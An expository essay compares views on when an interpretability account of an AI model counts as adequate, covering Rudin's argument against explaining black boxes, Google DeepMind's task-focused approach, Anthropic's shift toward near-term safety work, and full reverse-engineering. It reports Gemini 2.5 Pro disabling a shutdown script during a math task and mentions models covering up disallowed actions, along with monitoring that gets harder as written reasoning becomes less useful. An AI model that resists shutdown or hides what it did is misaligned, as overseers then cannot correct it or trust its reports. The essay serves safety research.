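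In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that draws on more than 130 factors. A short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately.

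For Rudin, an account of a high-stakes decision is adequate only if it is what actually makes the decision. This removes the gap between the summary and the model, although a transparent rule can still be unfair or mistaken. The main difficulty is extending the proposal to more complex tasks. COMPAS takes a table of facts about a person, but nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation. Google DeepMind sees some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable ones. Part of Rudin's advice still applies, since a company could use a language model to read receipts and a written rule to decide which expense claims to approve.

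Google DeepMind's team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but now judges an account by what it achieves. Researchers choose a task that tracks a real safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and add complexity only if these fail. Their investigation of shutdown resistance is a good example. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, rather than the short, dramatic explanation that it had a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

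On this view, an account is adequate if it makes correct predictions or solves the task better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind would apply the same standard to ambitious work, judging it by results on tasks and not by reconstruction error. This is a big improvement on fidelity scores that nobody can interpret, but the judgment then depends heavily on the choice of task. The team warns that researchers who optimize too hard for a task will fit its quirks. Critics also object that people can rarely predict the payoff of the most important discoveries. The team accepts that some of the field should do open-ended work, and calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

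Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Its long-term agenda had been to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that overseers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

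Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This implies that an explanation that is often wrong in its details can be adequate for deciding which transcripts deserve a closer look, provided that other methods confirm what it suggests and other defenses catch what it misses. It would not be adequate as the only reason to declare a model safe. Limiting NLAs to the first use seems right, given how many of their claims are false. That limit has to be maintained, however, because a monitor that nobody meant to rely on can gradually become the main defense if the others weaken.

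Some researchers still aim for the full mechanism. Cammarata thinks the field gave up on it for bad reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata is wary of reducing a network to a single score, and would rather study each neuron and circuit on its own terms, then test the explanations with many experiments. On this view, an adequate account explains the network's own parts and how they work together, and leaves very little unexplained.

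*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the purest form of the ambition as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Such a description would not depend on the third premise, because it would cover unaudited cases too. One obstacle is interference weights, the paper's term for connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior and exist because the components have to share a limited number of dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two components they join were never active together.

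A readable program would have to omit such connections, and the evidence for omitting them comes from ordinary text. An unusual prompt might activate both components at once and cause an omitted connection to affect the model's behavior. A full account of the expense model would therefore need to trace the path from the project code to the decision and explain why no other code could activate a path that ordinary claims never use.
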